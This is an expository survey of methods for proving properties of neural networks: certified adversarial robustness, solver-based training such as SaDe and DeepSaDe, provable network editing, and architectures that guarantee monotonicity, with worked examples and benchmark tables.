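Training on the adversarial loss alone produces networks that resist attacks but that verifiers cannot prove robust. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. It classified 73.6% of test images correctly, and 42.0% under a strong attack. But the verifier α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

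Leading methods therefore mix the two losses. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

α · (verified loss) + (1 − α) · (adversarial loss)

Part of this sum lies below the true worst case, so a low value doesn't prove anything, and a complete verifier has to check the network afterwards. Melis and colleagues use a similar mixture, in which an adversarially trained "teacher" network supplies the target outputs for the attacked images. In one test, as they lowered the weight α of the verified loss from 0.05 to 0.0005, ordinary accuracy rose, while the share of provable images rose at first and then collapsed.

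Surprisingly, the loose interval bounds work best here. Networks trained on tighter linear bounds consistently perform worse, even though those bounds lie closer to the true worst case. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations. Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder to minimise. Mao and colleagues showed that training on interval bounds changes the network until interval bounds fit it closely, whereas training on other bounds doesn't.

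The toy network makes this second explanation concrete. Its function has another form:

c·[ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)] = c·[0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x)] for every x from 0 to 1

In the form on the left, two neurons cancel each other, and interval bounds don't account for the cancellation. The form on the right has only one neuron, whose value lies between 0 and 0.5, so the interval limit is exactly 0.5c. B is then zero for every c up to 1.6 without any splitting. Training can move a network with enough neurons from the left form to the right, and a loss on interval bounds encourages this change. A loss on linear bounds doesn't, because those bounds are already exact for the left form.

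### How much can certified training prove?

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier proves that every image in the box gets the correct label. Ladner and colleagues list six networks trained with MTL-IBP. α,β-CROWN checked each network on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a harder collection with 200 classes.

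| Data and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

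In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 proof attempts timed out. For the wide network at 2/255, certified accuracy could be as high as 74.6% if all the timed-out properties were true. The timeouts hardly matter at 8/255, where the network that Melis and colleagues trained withstood a strong attack on 36.7% of test images and the verifier proved robustness on 35.8%. For nearly all the other images, the network either misclassifies the original image or has a known counterexample, so a faster verifier would add less than one percentage point to certified accuracy.

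The 35.8% is the best result for ReLU networks at 8/255 in that comparison. A network called SortNet reached 40.4%, with 54.8% ordinary accuracy. Its architecture ensures that no output changes by more than the largest change to any input value, so a large enough gap between the top two scores proves that the prediction will stay the same. SortNet does much worse than the best ReLU networks at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet.

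Progress at the larger perturbation, 8/255, has been slow. Plain interval training, which dates from 2018, reaches 35.3% when well tuned. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (IBP is interval bound propagation), Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned four methods with equal budgets and compared the full range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. All four, including the oldest, contributed to the best trade-offs at 8/255, but the newer methods were clearly ahead at smaller perturbations.

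The published figures are also somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate images, the test results were always worse. Each proof remains valid, but the percentages overstate the share of new images that would get one.

Proving these results also takes a long time. Checking the MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and left the best trade-offs unchanged, so Kaulen and colleagues argue that training should aim for networks that are quick to verify.

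All these proofs cover small boxes around test images, and a new photograph almost certainly lies outside all of them. A user can run the verifier on the new photograph, but without the correct label it can prove only that small changes don't change the network's answer, not that the answer is right. Extending the guarantee to every possible image would require partitioning a domain with 3,072 features, and the bound-based method for certificates already takes more than a day with five features.

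## Can a constraint solver choose the weights?

Training on bounds or on counterexamples relies on gradient descent to choose the weights, but it may never find weights that a verifier can prove correct. Goyal and colleagues developed SaDe for linear models and DeepSaDe for neural networks, which instead translate the rule about inputs into a condition on the weights. A solver then searches for weights that meet this condition and fit the data.

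### From a rule about inputs to a rule about weights

Take the model f(x) = ax + b and the rule

ax + b ≤ 1 for every x from 0 to 1

As with the toy lender, it is enough to check the two ends of the interval, so the rule holds exactly when

b ≤ 1 and a + b ≤ 1

The two remaining inequalities constrain the weights and no longer contain the input x. Every pair (a, b) that satisfies them gives a model that obeys the rule at all of the infinitely many inputs.

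Logicians call this step quantifier elimination, because it removes the quantifier "for every". *Recent Developments in Real Quantifier Elimination and Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition* (England, 2024) gives the example that "x² + bx + 1 > 0 for every real x" is equivalent to −2 < b < 2. The parabola is lowest at x = −b/2, where its value is 1 − b²/4, which is positive exactly when b lies between −2 and 2.

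In the 1940s the logician Alfred Tarski showed that quantifier elimination is always possible for polynomial inequalities over the real numbers. The best-known general method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, dates from the 1970s. It divides the space of the variables into cells in which no polynomial changes sign, so it only has to test one point in each cell. For England's parabola, the variables b and x span a plane, and 17 cells are enough.

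The computation the method needs grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. For example, 2^(2^n) is 16 for n = 2, 65,536 for n = 4 and about 2 × 10^19 for n = 6. England writes that decades of improvements have made many more problems practical to solve but have not changed this growth. Nalbach and Ábrahám (2025) write in *A Variant of Non-uniform Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition for Real Quantifier Elimination* that the method is still the only complete algorithm used in practice for such problems.

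Rules with a simpler form allow a cheaper method. Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2024), in *PolyQEnt*, present a tool that replaces "for every x" with "there are numbers λ". For linear rules it relies on a classic theorem, Farkas' lemma. In the example, the lemma implies that the rule holds exactly when there are three numbers λ_0, λ_1, λ_2 ≥ 0 for which

1 − ax − b = λ_0 + λ_1·x + λ_2·(1 − x)

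The right-hand side can't be negative when x is between 0 and 1, so finding such numbers proves the rule. Matching coefficients on the two sides gives λ_2 = λ_1 + a and 1 − b = λ_0 + λ_2. These equations have a non-negative solution exactly when b ≤ 1 and a + b ≤ 1, the same condition as before.

Searching for a few extra numbers is much easier for a solver than reasoning about every x. On problems about whether computer programs terminate, PolyQEnt performed far better than the SMT solvers Z3 and CVC5 on the original "for every" statements. Goyal and colleagues instead gave the "for every" statements directly to Z3.

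The derived condition can be stricter than necessary, which only excludes some good models, but the guarantee fails if it is too weak. Goyal and colleagues give an example that is slightly too strict. They translate "ax + b > 0 for every x > 0" into a > 0 and b > 0, although a = 0 and b = 1 would also work.

### Fitting the data with MaxSMT

The model must also fit the data. Goyal and colleagues looked for an optimisation method that could minimise a loss under "for every" constraints on continuous inputs, and found none. One difficulty is that a solver treats both the weight a and the input x as unknowns, so their product makes the problem nonlinear even for a linear model. Z3 can minimise a function, but not under "for every" constraints on continuous inputs.

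They therefore replaced the loss with a count. In a MaxSMT problem, the solver must satisfy every hard constraint and as many optional constraints as possible. The rule is the hard constraint, and each training example contributes several optional ones. For a numerical target y they have the form

y − e ≤ f(x) ≤ y + e

with a different tolerance e for each. A prediction close to y satisfies all of them, and one further away satisfies only the looser ones. For yes-or-no predictions, the optional constraints require the score to lie above τ for positive examples and below −τ for negative ones, again for several values of τ.

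Suppose the model ax + b has two training examples, with target 0.4 at x = 0 and target 1.2 at x = 1. Tolerances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on each example give six optional constraints. The tightest one at x = 1 requires a + b ≥ 1.1, which contradicts the rule. The other five all hold when a + b = 1 and b is between 0.3 and 0.5. The solver's model therefore predicts exactly 1 at x = 1, which is as close to the target of 1.2 as the rule allows.

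Goyal and colleagues implemented the Fu-Malik algorithm on top of Z3 to find such solutions. It starts by requiring all the constraints at once. If that is impossible, it finds a minimal set of constraints that can't all hold, allows exactly one optional constraint in that set to fail, and tries again. In the example, it succeeds after one round.

Larger data sets contain many more conflicts. With three tolerances, an example can satisfy three, two, one or none of its constraints, so 30 examples have 4^30 possible outcomes, or about 10^18. The algorithm doesn't try them all, but its work can still grow exponentially with the number of examples. In Goyal and colleagues' preliminary experiments, it became too slow beyond a few dozen examples.

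### SaDe

SaDe, short for "satisfiability descent", avoids this problem by giving the solver only five examples at a time and using the gradient to guide the search. The solver first finds weights that obey the rule and fit one batch. SaDe then computes the gradient of the ordinary loss at these weights, using all the training data.

The method uses only the sign of each weight's gradient. In the next step, a weight may rise by up to α if its gradient is negative, or fall by up to α if its gradient is positive. These ranges form a box with sides of length α and the current weights at one corner. The solver searches this box for weights that obey the rule and satisfy as many of the next batch's optional constraints as possible.

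Suppose the current weights in the example are (a, b) = (0.5, 0.4). The prediction at x = 0 is right, and the prediction at x = 1 is 0.9, which is 0.3 too low. The gradient of the sum of squared errors is −0.6 for both weights, so an ordinary gradient step with a learning rate of 1/3 raises them to (0.7, 0.6). This breaks the rule because a + b is now 1.3.

With α = 0.5, SaDe's box is

0.5 ≤ a ≤ 1 and 0.4 ≤ b ≤ 0.9

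The rule a + b ≤ 1 excludes all but 2% of the box, leaving a triangle with corners at (0.5, 0.4), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5). The current weights satisfy four of the six optional constraints, while every point on the triangle's sloping side, where a + b = 1, satisfies five. The solver will return one of those points.

The count is the same at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), although the squared error is 0.04 at the first point and 0.05 at the second. If the solver picks (0.5, 0.5), both gradients are still negative there, so the new box only allows the weights to rise. The rule doesn't allow either weight to rise, so the only admissible point in the box is (0.5, 0.5) itself. Reaching the better model at (0.6, 0.4) would require lowering b, which the gradient's signs rule out. SaDe can therefore get stuck at weights that obey the rule but have a higher error than other weights that also obey it.

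If a search fails, SaDe reverses the signs of the gradient and continues with the next batch. Goyal and colleagues call this a restart. They define the box to include the current weights, which already obey the rule, so for a linear model at least one solution always exists, although they expected some boxes to contain none. Searches can still fail because the solver has only five seconds for each. SaDe stores every solution it finds and returns the one with the lowest loss.

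For linear models, the guarantee reduced accuracy only slightly. SaDe classified 78.0% of loans correctly, against 78.4% for semantic-based regularisation, one of the two published penalties. On music genres it reached 80.8%, against 82.9%. On household expenses its squared error was lower, at 192 against 243, but results varied so much between runs that none of these differences was significant. Training took about 1.6 times as long on loans, 6 times as long on music and 27 times as long on expenses. Goyal and colleagues couldn't train neural networks this way because Z3 was either too slow or unable to solve the problem.

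### DeepSaDe

A network's output is a weighted sum of the values in its last hidden layer. If the earlier layers stay fixed, the last layer is a linear model of those values, and a solver can choose its weights. But the rule is about the original inputs, so Goyal and colleagues had to restate it in terms of the last hidden layer's values.

Interval bound propagation starts from the limits on the original features and calculates a lower and an upper limit for each value in the last hidden layer. These limits form a box that contains the hidden values produced by every permitted input. If the last layer obeys the rule for every point in this box, the whole network obeys it for every permitted input.

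Many rules also mention a feature, such as income, that the hidden layers would mix with the others. DeepSaDe adds skip connections, which copy the features in the rule unchanged to the last hidden layer. The loan rule then becomes

for every x′ in the hidden box: if income(x′) < 5000 and credit history(x′) = 0, then the score for "no loan" is higher than the score for "loan"

Before training, the solver finds last-layer weights that obey the rule for a network with random lower layers. Each training step then has five parts:

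1. The program computes the gradients and, from the current lower layers, the hidden box.
2. It tests several points along the ordinary gradient step for the last layer, starting with the furthest, and accepts the first that obeys the rule. Checking given weights is faster than searching for new ones.
3. If none obeys the rule, the solver searches a box around the current weights, as in SaDe. If that fails too, the program tries again with the next batch and flips the signs of the last-layer gradients at random.
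4. Once it has admissible weights, the program tests the network on validation data and keeps a copy if it is the best so far.
5. Gradient descent updates the lower layers.

The program must save the network before it updates the lower layers, because the update can invalidate the proof. Suppose the output must be at most 1, the only hidden neuron is h = ReLU(v·x), with x from 0 to 1, and the last layer computes 0.6h + 0.4. If v = 1, h lies between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 1. If gradient descent raises v to 1.2, h can reach 1.2 and the output can reach 1.12, which breaks the rule even though the last layer hasn't changed. The proof relied on the old range of h, so it covers only the network from before the update.

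In the next step, the program computes a new hidden box, and the solver has to find weights for it. The current weights may no longer be admissible, so in DeepSaDe, unlike SaDe, the search box may contain no solution.

Goyal and colleagues describe the interval limits as very wide, which leaves the solver fewer weights to choose from. The hidden box includes combinations of values that no input can produce, and the weights have to satisfy the constraint for those too. For the earlier toy network c·[ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)], the solver could again accept c only up to 0.8, half the maximum the rule permits.

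Skip connections add more impossible combinations of hidden values. The hidden box treats the copied income as independent of the other hidden values, even though they also depend on income. So the solver must choose weights that satisfy the expense rule even for a household with the lowest copied income and hidden values that only a rich household could produce. Tightening the bounds would remove some of these combinations, but Goyal and colleagues left that to future work.

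### Accuracy and training time

Every network DeepSaDe trained satisfied its rules on every prediction, as the proof guarantees. The table compares the accuracy and training time of these networks with those of networks trained without a guarantee. As before, accuracy is measured only on examples whose labels satisfy the rule.

| Task | Measure | DeepSaDe | Comparison network | DeepSaDe's training time | Comparison's training time |
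|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses | squared error (lower is better) | 38.4 | 30.5 (penalty) | 102,341 s | 227 s |
| Loans | accuracy | 80.0% | 80.2% (semantic loss) | 447 s | 45 s |
| Music | accuracy | 80.1% | 82.5% (semantic loss) | 6,580 s | 101 s |
| Four digits | fully correct answers | 6.6% | 23.9% (no penalty) | 227,928 s | 3,215 s |
| Sushi | fully correct rankings | 11.1% | 4.1% (semantic loss) | 17,586 s | 298 s |

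On the loan data, the guarantee barely reduced accuracy, but training took ten times as long. On the expense data, the squared error rose by about a quarter, and training took 28 hours instead of under four minutes. DeepSaDe made only five passes through the data in that time, while the penalty method made ten.

Accuracy fell much more on the digit task. DeepSaDe removed the plain network's violations but also lost nearly three quarters of the fully correct answers. Training took more than two and a half days, even though the networks were small, with 14 neurons in the last hidden layer for the expense task and ten for all the other tasks.

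DeepSaDe satisfied the sushi rule and got more rankings right than the penalty, but this can't be interpreted as successful learning, because the way Goyal and colleagues encoded the rule forces the network to give everybody the same ranking. For each sushi, the network has four outputs, one for each place in the ranking, and exactly one of them must be positive at every point of the hidden box. These outputs change continuously, so between a point where one output is positive and a point where a different one is, there must be a point where two are positive or none is. The rule forbids both, so the same outputs must be positive throughout the box.

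Four sushi have 24 possible rankings, so a random guess is right about 4.2% of the time. The network trained with semantic loss did no better. DeepSaDe's 11.1% could come from always giving a popular ranking. The plain network got 75.69% of individual outputs right, only slightly above the 75% it would get by answering "no" to all 16 questions. The proof is valid, but the hard constraint ruled out every model that responds to a person's preferences. A better encoding would have the network score the 24 rankings and return the highest-scoring one, which is a proper ranking whatever the weights are.

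### Linear programming in place of SMT

Goyal and colleagues expected better solvers to extend their method to larger networks. They also suggested a faster MaxSMT search that may not find the best solution. Later work has mostly replaced the SMT solver. *Training with Hard Constraints*, which cites DeepSaDe, for example, gets its guarantee from a loss on worst-case bounds.

The closest successor appeared in 2024. Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, keep the idea of solving for weights that are valid on a whole region, but they use linear programming. Their method, PREPARED, starts with a trained network N and looks for the smallest change to its weights that ensures

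for every x in P: N(x) lies in Q

Here P and Q are polytopes, regions that a list of linear inequalities describes. A box is the simplest case.

PREPARED treats the limits on each neuron as unknowns, along with the weights. Suppose an input x lies between l and u, and its weight w is unknown. The product w·x can't exceed v if

v ≥ l·w and v ≥ u·w

Since l and u are known numbers, both conditions are linear in w. A ReLU's upper limit must be at least zero and at least the upper limit of its input, and these conditions are also linear. For the lower limit, the method uses a straight line below the ReLU's graph. The method links these conditions from layer to layer and requires the final limits to lie in Q.

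For the model ax + b, the conditions are v ≥ 0, v ≥ a and v + b ≤ 1, which again amount to b ≤ 1 and a + b ≤ 1. Suppose ordinary training ends at a = 0.7 and b = 0.6, which breaks the rule. If we measure an edit by its largest change to any single weight, the smallest edit that restores the rule gives a = 0.55 and b = 0.45.

In a deeper layer, the limits on the inputs are unknown, so multiplying them by unknown weights would make the problem nonlinear. PREPARED therefore keeps those weights fixed and changes only the neurons' biases. The resulting linear programme can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the network, but its conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so the method can fail to find an edit even when one exists.

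Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on networks from the 2022 verification contest. It repaired the network in all 423 cases where one property was violated, taking at most 45 seconds each. Two earlier editing methods, which they combined with a verifier, repaired 185 and 117 of these cases within ten minutes each. When a network had to satisfy all its properties at once, PREPARED succeeded in 62 of 66 cases. The contest supplies no data for measuring accuracy, so these tests don't show how much the edits damaged the networks' predictions.

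In one test, an image classifier with 17.2 million parameters misclassified 50 foggy photographs. In 88 seconds, PREPARED found weights that provably classified all 50 correctly, even if every colour value changed by up to 0.5/255. The new weights lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 79.2% to 75.3%. This network is far larger than any that DeepSaDe trained, but the guarantee covers only the 50 photographs and these small changes to them. Allowing larger changes would make the limits looser, as it does for a verifier.

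Tao and Thakur tested a guarantee over a larger region. They trained a network to predict how a hot plume moves through the Earth's mantle, then edited it to conserve mass for every input in the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The error in mass conservation fell from about 10^−5 to 10^−12, the same as in the reference simulation. The prediction error rose from 0.26% to 0.50%, and the total training time rose from 395 to 684 seconds. The rule was a linear equation, and linear equations are a much narrower class than the formulas that an SMT solver accepts.

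*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) still describes direct use of an SMT solver as limited to small networks. Its own method, ProGrad, uses linear programming to control how a network's output changes when its input changes. ProGrad fixes which ReLUs are active at each chosen input, which makes the gradient there linear in the weights it edits. It works on networks as large as the image classifier ResNet-152 and on the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3. But it guarantees the constraint only at the chosen inputs, so the network may still break it between them.

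## Can a network be built so that it is always monotonic?

A designer can restrict the form of a network so that it is monotonic for every choice of weights, meaning that its output never falls when a chosen input rises. Gradient descent can then set the weights freely, and the trained network doesn't need to be checked for monotonicity. Solvers and verifiers, by contrast, work on one network at a time, and their proofs no longer apply when the weights change.

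### Non-negative weights

Suppose no weight in the network is negative. Raising one of a neuron's inputs then can't lower its weighted sum. It also can't lower the neuron's output if the activation function never falls as its input rises, which is true of ReLU and the sigmoid. So raising an input of the network can't lower any value in the first layer. Those values are the inputs to the second layer, so the same argument applies there and in every later layer up to the output. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives this proof as a short induction over the layers. The proof doesn't depend on the training data or on any limits on the inputs, so the network stays monotonic even when trained on examples that aren't, though such examples can make it less accurate.

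Ordinary gradient descent could push a weight below zero. To prevent this, the designer can train an unrestricted number v and use v² or |v| as the weight. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) describes a cruder method, which resets negative weights to zero after each training step. The constant each neuron adds can have either sign, because it doesn't multiply an input.

Most rules concern only some of the features. A lender may want the score to rise with income, fall with existing debt and depend on age in any way the data suggest. The recipe in *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025), which models an internal energy that rises with entropy and falls with volume, sets the signs in the first layer feature by feature:

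weight = |v| if the output must rise with the feature
weight = −|v| if the output must fall with the feature
weight = v if the feature is free

All later layers use |v|. More income or less debt then raises every first-layer value or leaves it unchanged, and the later layers preserve that order. A change in age can raise or lower the first-layer values.

### Why ReLU makes these networks convex

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, so its slope never decreases. ReLU is convex. A weighted sum of convex functions is also convex if the weights are non-negative, and so is the ReLU of a convex function. A ReLU network with non-negative weights can therefore represent only convex functions.

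For the lender, this means that each extra thousand dollars of income must raise the score at least as much as the thousand before it. We would expect the opposite in practice, because extra income matters less to someone who is already rich. The limit also applies to the free features, so the score could be lowest in middle age but not highest. It even rules out the small network from the discussion of verifiers, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5). That network is monotonic, since it rises to 0.5 and levels off, but it needs the negative weight.

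More neurons don't help. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, give the example of √x for x between 0 and 1, where such a network must be wrong by 1/8 somewhere. To see why, let e be the largest error of a convex function N. The point x = ¼ lies a quarter of the way from 0 to 1, so

N(¼) ≤ ¾·N(0) + ¼·N(1) ≤ ¾·e + ¼·(1 + e) = ¼ + e

But √¼ = ½, so N(¼) must be at least ½ − e. Both bounds can hold only if e is at least 1/8. The straight line x + 1/8 already achieves this error, so even a network with a million neurons can't do better.

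The traditional solution uses an activation that levels off at both ends, such as the sigmoid. Mikulincer and Reichman studied the extreme case, a threshold neuron that jumps from 0 to 1. They proved that four layers of such neurons with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotonic function on a box, however many inputs it has. The best earlier construction needed one more layer than there are inputs. But a threshold neuron has a slope of zero on either side of its jump, so gradient descent can't train it. Sigmoids can be trained, but slowly, and a network that ends in sigmoids has a bounded output, so it can't continue a trend beyond the data.

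### Activations that level off on alternating sides

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that each activation needs to level off on only one side, as long as the side alternates from layer to layer. ReLU levels off on the left. Its mirror image, min(z, 0), levels off on the right. Together they make an approximate step:

s(x) = ReLU(min(10x − 0.5, 0) + 1)

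| x | 10x − 0.5 | min(10x − 0.5, 0) | s(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Both weights, 10 and 1, are positive, yet the function is not convex. It rises from 0 to 1 between x = −0.05 and x = 0.05, and replacing 10 with a larger number makes the rise steeper.

Their main theorem states that three hidden layers of this type can fit any monotonic data exactly. "Monotonic data" means that if one point is at least as large as another in every feature, its target is at least as high. With ReLU and its mirror image, the construction can be quite simple:

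1. Take a point p and a point q with a higher target. Some feature k must be larger at q than at p, since otherwise the data would not be monotonic. The neuron ReLU(x_k − p_k) is zero at p and positive at q.
2. For each point p, add up these neurons with a large weight and compute min(sum − 1, 0). The result is −1 at p and 0 at every point with a higher target.
3. For each target value t, add up the second-layer values of all points with targets below t and compute ReLU(sum + 1). The result is 1 at every point with a target of t or more and 0 at every other point in the data.

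The output layer adds the steps between target values. If the targets are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the output is 0.2 plus 0.3 times the neuron for 0.5 plus 0.4 times the neuron for 0.9. No weight is negative.

If a monotonic network matches a monotonic target function at enough points, it must also be close to the target between them. When the two functions agree at the corners of a small box, both lie between their shared values at the lowest and highest corners everywhere inside it. They can differ by at most the amount the target rises across the box, so a fine enough grid of points gives a close approximation everywhere. Without monotonicity, fitting points is normally no evidence about the inputs between them, as the network with the hidden bump showed.

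Sartor and colleagues also showed that non-positive weights work with ordinary ReLU. The product of two negative weights is positive, so a network with an even number of such layers is still monotonic. The first negative weight also flips the ReLU, so it levels off for large inputs instead of small ones. For example, 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x), where both weights are −1, equals the levelling-off function that non-negative weights couldn't produce. Four layers with non-positive weights are enough to approximate any monotonic function.

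In practice, they recommend a layer that needs no restriction on its weights:

y = W⁺·σ(x) + W⁻·σ(−x) + b

W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Since σ(−x) falls as x rises, multiplying it by a negative weight gives a term that rises. The sign of each weight now determines the side on which its activation levels off, and training can choose that sign. The new layer also makes gradients less likely to vanish or explode. Sartor and colleagues measured the average gradient in untrained networks with 128 neurons per layer. As they increased the depth from four to ten hidden layers, it fell from 0.0019 to 0.00099 with sigmoids and rose from 3.5 to 3,311 with non-negative weights and ReLU. With the new layer, it rose from 0.010 to 1.26.

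Even if a type of network can approximate every monotonic function, it may need to be unreasonably large to approximate some of them. Mikulincer and Reichman constructed a monotonic function of d inputs that ordinary threshold networks can approximate with a number of neurons polynomial in d. Threshold networks with non-negative weights need exponentially many neurons to approximate it even to within ½. Nobody knows how often such functions arise in applications.

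### Lookup tables and integrals

A lattice is a lookup table that interpolates between its entries. With two features from 0 to 1, it stores a value θ for each corner of the square and computes

f(x, y) = (1 − x)(1 − y)·θ_00 + x(1 − y)·θ_10 + (1 − x)y·θ_01 + xy·θ_11

The slope in the x direction is (1 − y)(θ_10 − θ_00) + y(θ_11 − θ_01). It is never negative if neither difference is negative, and the cases y = 0 and y = 1 show that both conditions are necessary. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) proves that, for any number of features, comparing neighbouring entries is enough to determine whether the function is monotonic over the whole box. If a feature doesn't need to be monotonic, the designer drops the comparisons in its direction.

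With D features, the table has 2^D entries, and monotonicity in every feature requires D·2^(D−1) comparisons, which is 80 for five features and 3.8 billion for 28. Deep lattice networks avoid this growth by combining many small lattices with one-dimensional curves and linear layers, each of which preserves order. *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) describes them as flexible enough to fit any relationship while constraining only the chosen features.

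Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, start from the slope instead. They let an ordinary network f produce only positive outputs and integrate it:

F(x) = β + ∫ f(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = x

F rises because its slope is f(x), which is positive. Free features can enter f and β in any way, but the construction handles only one monotonic input. The proof also assumes an exact integral, while a computer approximates it from the values of f at a limited number of points. Suppose f is 1 up to t = 0.9 and then drops to 0.1 at t = 1. A crude rule that averages f at the two ends and multiplies by the length gives 0.9 at x = 0.9 and 0.55 at x = 1, so the computed output falls. Wehenkel and Louppe use a much more accurate rule, which makes such errors small but doesn't rule them out.

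### Guarantees for freely trained networks

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, avoid restrictions on individual weights. They train a ReLU network with a penalty on negative slopes and then try to prove that no negative slope remains. For a network with one hidden layer, the slope in feature ℓ is

sum of a_i·w_iℓ over all active neurons i

where w_iℓ is the weight from the feature to neuron i and a_i is the weight from that neuron to the output. A mixed-integer solver, with an on-off switch for each neuron, searches the whole box for the smallest value of this sum. If it isn't negative for any of the chosen features, the network is monotonic on the box.

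The solver can certify networks that would fail a check based only on the signs of their weights. For example, in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), the second neuron contributes a slope of −1 when it is active, but the first neuron is then also active and contributes +1, so the total slope is never negative. In one of Liu and colleagues' certified networks, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a monotonic feature to the output had a negative product of weights.

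Each training step computes the penalty on 1,024 new random inputs. If the solver can't prove that the smallest slope is non-negative, the program multiplies the penalty's weight by ten and trains again, repeating this until the proof succeeds. With 100 hidden neurons, the proof took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer, but exact solutions become impractical at around 1,000 switches. Liu and colleagues therefore split deeper networks into two-layer blocks and prove that each block is monotonic, which is sufficient but stricter than necessary. To leave the other features free, they cut the connections between the monotonic features and half of the neurons in each block, and drop the constraint on that half.

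They also give an example of why the proof is needed. For one person in a data set of criminal records, plots showed a penalty-trained network's risk score rising with each of the four features that should raise it. But changing several of those features at once revealed a violation.

COMET, the tool that Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) present in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, combines two techniques. During training, a solver takes each training point and searches the box for the inputs that break the rule most severely when paired with it, however far away they lie. The program adds these counterexamples to the data and retrains. This removed 62% of the counterexamples on test data on average, so it gives no guarantee. The guarantee comes from a correction at prediction time. Instead of the network's own output f(x), COMET returns

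highest f(x′) over all x′ in the box that are no larger than x in the monotonic features and equal to x in the others

Imagine a model that predicts house prices of 210, 200 and 190 thousand dollars for two, three and four rooms, and lower prices for smaller houses. COMET returns 210 for all three. Raising x only enlarges the set of inputs x′ to search, so the maximum can't fall. This is true for any function f, including a badly trained one. The method also avoids having to decide which of two conflicting predictions is wrong, because it always raises the lower one. (A mirror-image version always lowers the higher one.)

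The correction requires a solver call for every prediction. On fuel-consumption data this added a few seconds, whereas finding the worst pair of inputs anywhere in the box took 48 minutes for a single feature. The time grows with the size of the network. If the network is deployed without the solver, it is no longer guaranteed to be monotonic.

Later papers describe these methods inconsistently. Sartor and colleagues write in their review of earlier work that certification with a mixed-integer solver does not guarantee monotonicity, but in their experiments they list both Liu and colleagues' networks and COMET among the methods that do. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) counts Liu and colleagues' method among the architectures but describes it as verified after training. The original papers show that every network Liu and colleagues' procedure returns is provably monotonic on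 the box, though nothing ensures that the procedure will return one. COMET's corrected predictions are always monotonic, but its retraining does not guarantee monotonicity.

Tan (2026) argues in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* that a regulated model should remain monotonic when its owner retrains or fine-tunes it. Unlike a built-in guarantee, Liu and colleagues' proof applies to one set of weights, so the owner would have to repeat it after every update.

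### Accuracy

Sartor and colleagues compared their layer with earlier methods on five data sets. The table also includes results from the original COMET paper. The min-max network in the table divides increasing linear functions into groups, takes the largest value in each group, and outputs the smallest of those values.

| Method | Reoffending (accuracy) | Blog comments (error) | Loan default (accuracy) | Fuel consumption (squared error) | Heart disease (accuracy) |
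|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% | 0.149 | 65.4% | 7.34 | 94% |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 0.154 | 65.2% | 10.31 | 89% |
| Liu and colleagues | 68.8% | 0.159 | 65.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 0.161 | 65.1% | 13.34 | 86% |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 0.163 | 64.9% | 10.14 | 75% |
| Monotonic XGBoost | 68.5% | 0.176 | 63.7% | not reported | not reported |
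| COMET | not reported | not reported | not reported | 8.81 | 86% |

All the neural networks are within half a percentage point of one another on loan default, the largest data set, with about half a million loans. The gaps are larger on fuel consumption and heart disease. Many of the figures for earlier methods match those in older papers, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gaps. For instance, Liu and colleagues reported 67.3% on reoffending for a network with non-negative weights and the same structure as their own ReLU networks. The sigmoid version in the table reaches 69.3%, better than Liu and colleagues' certified network.

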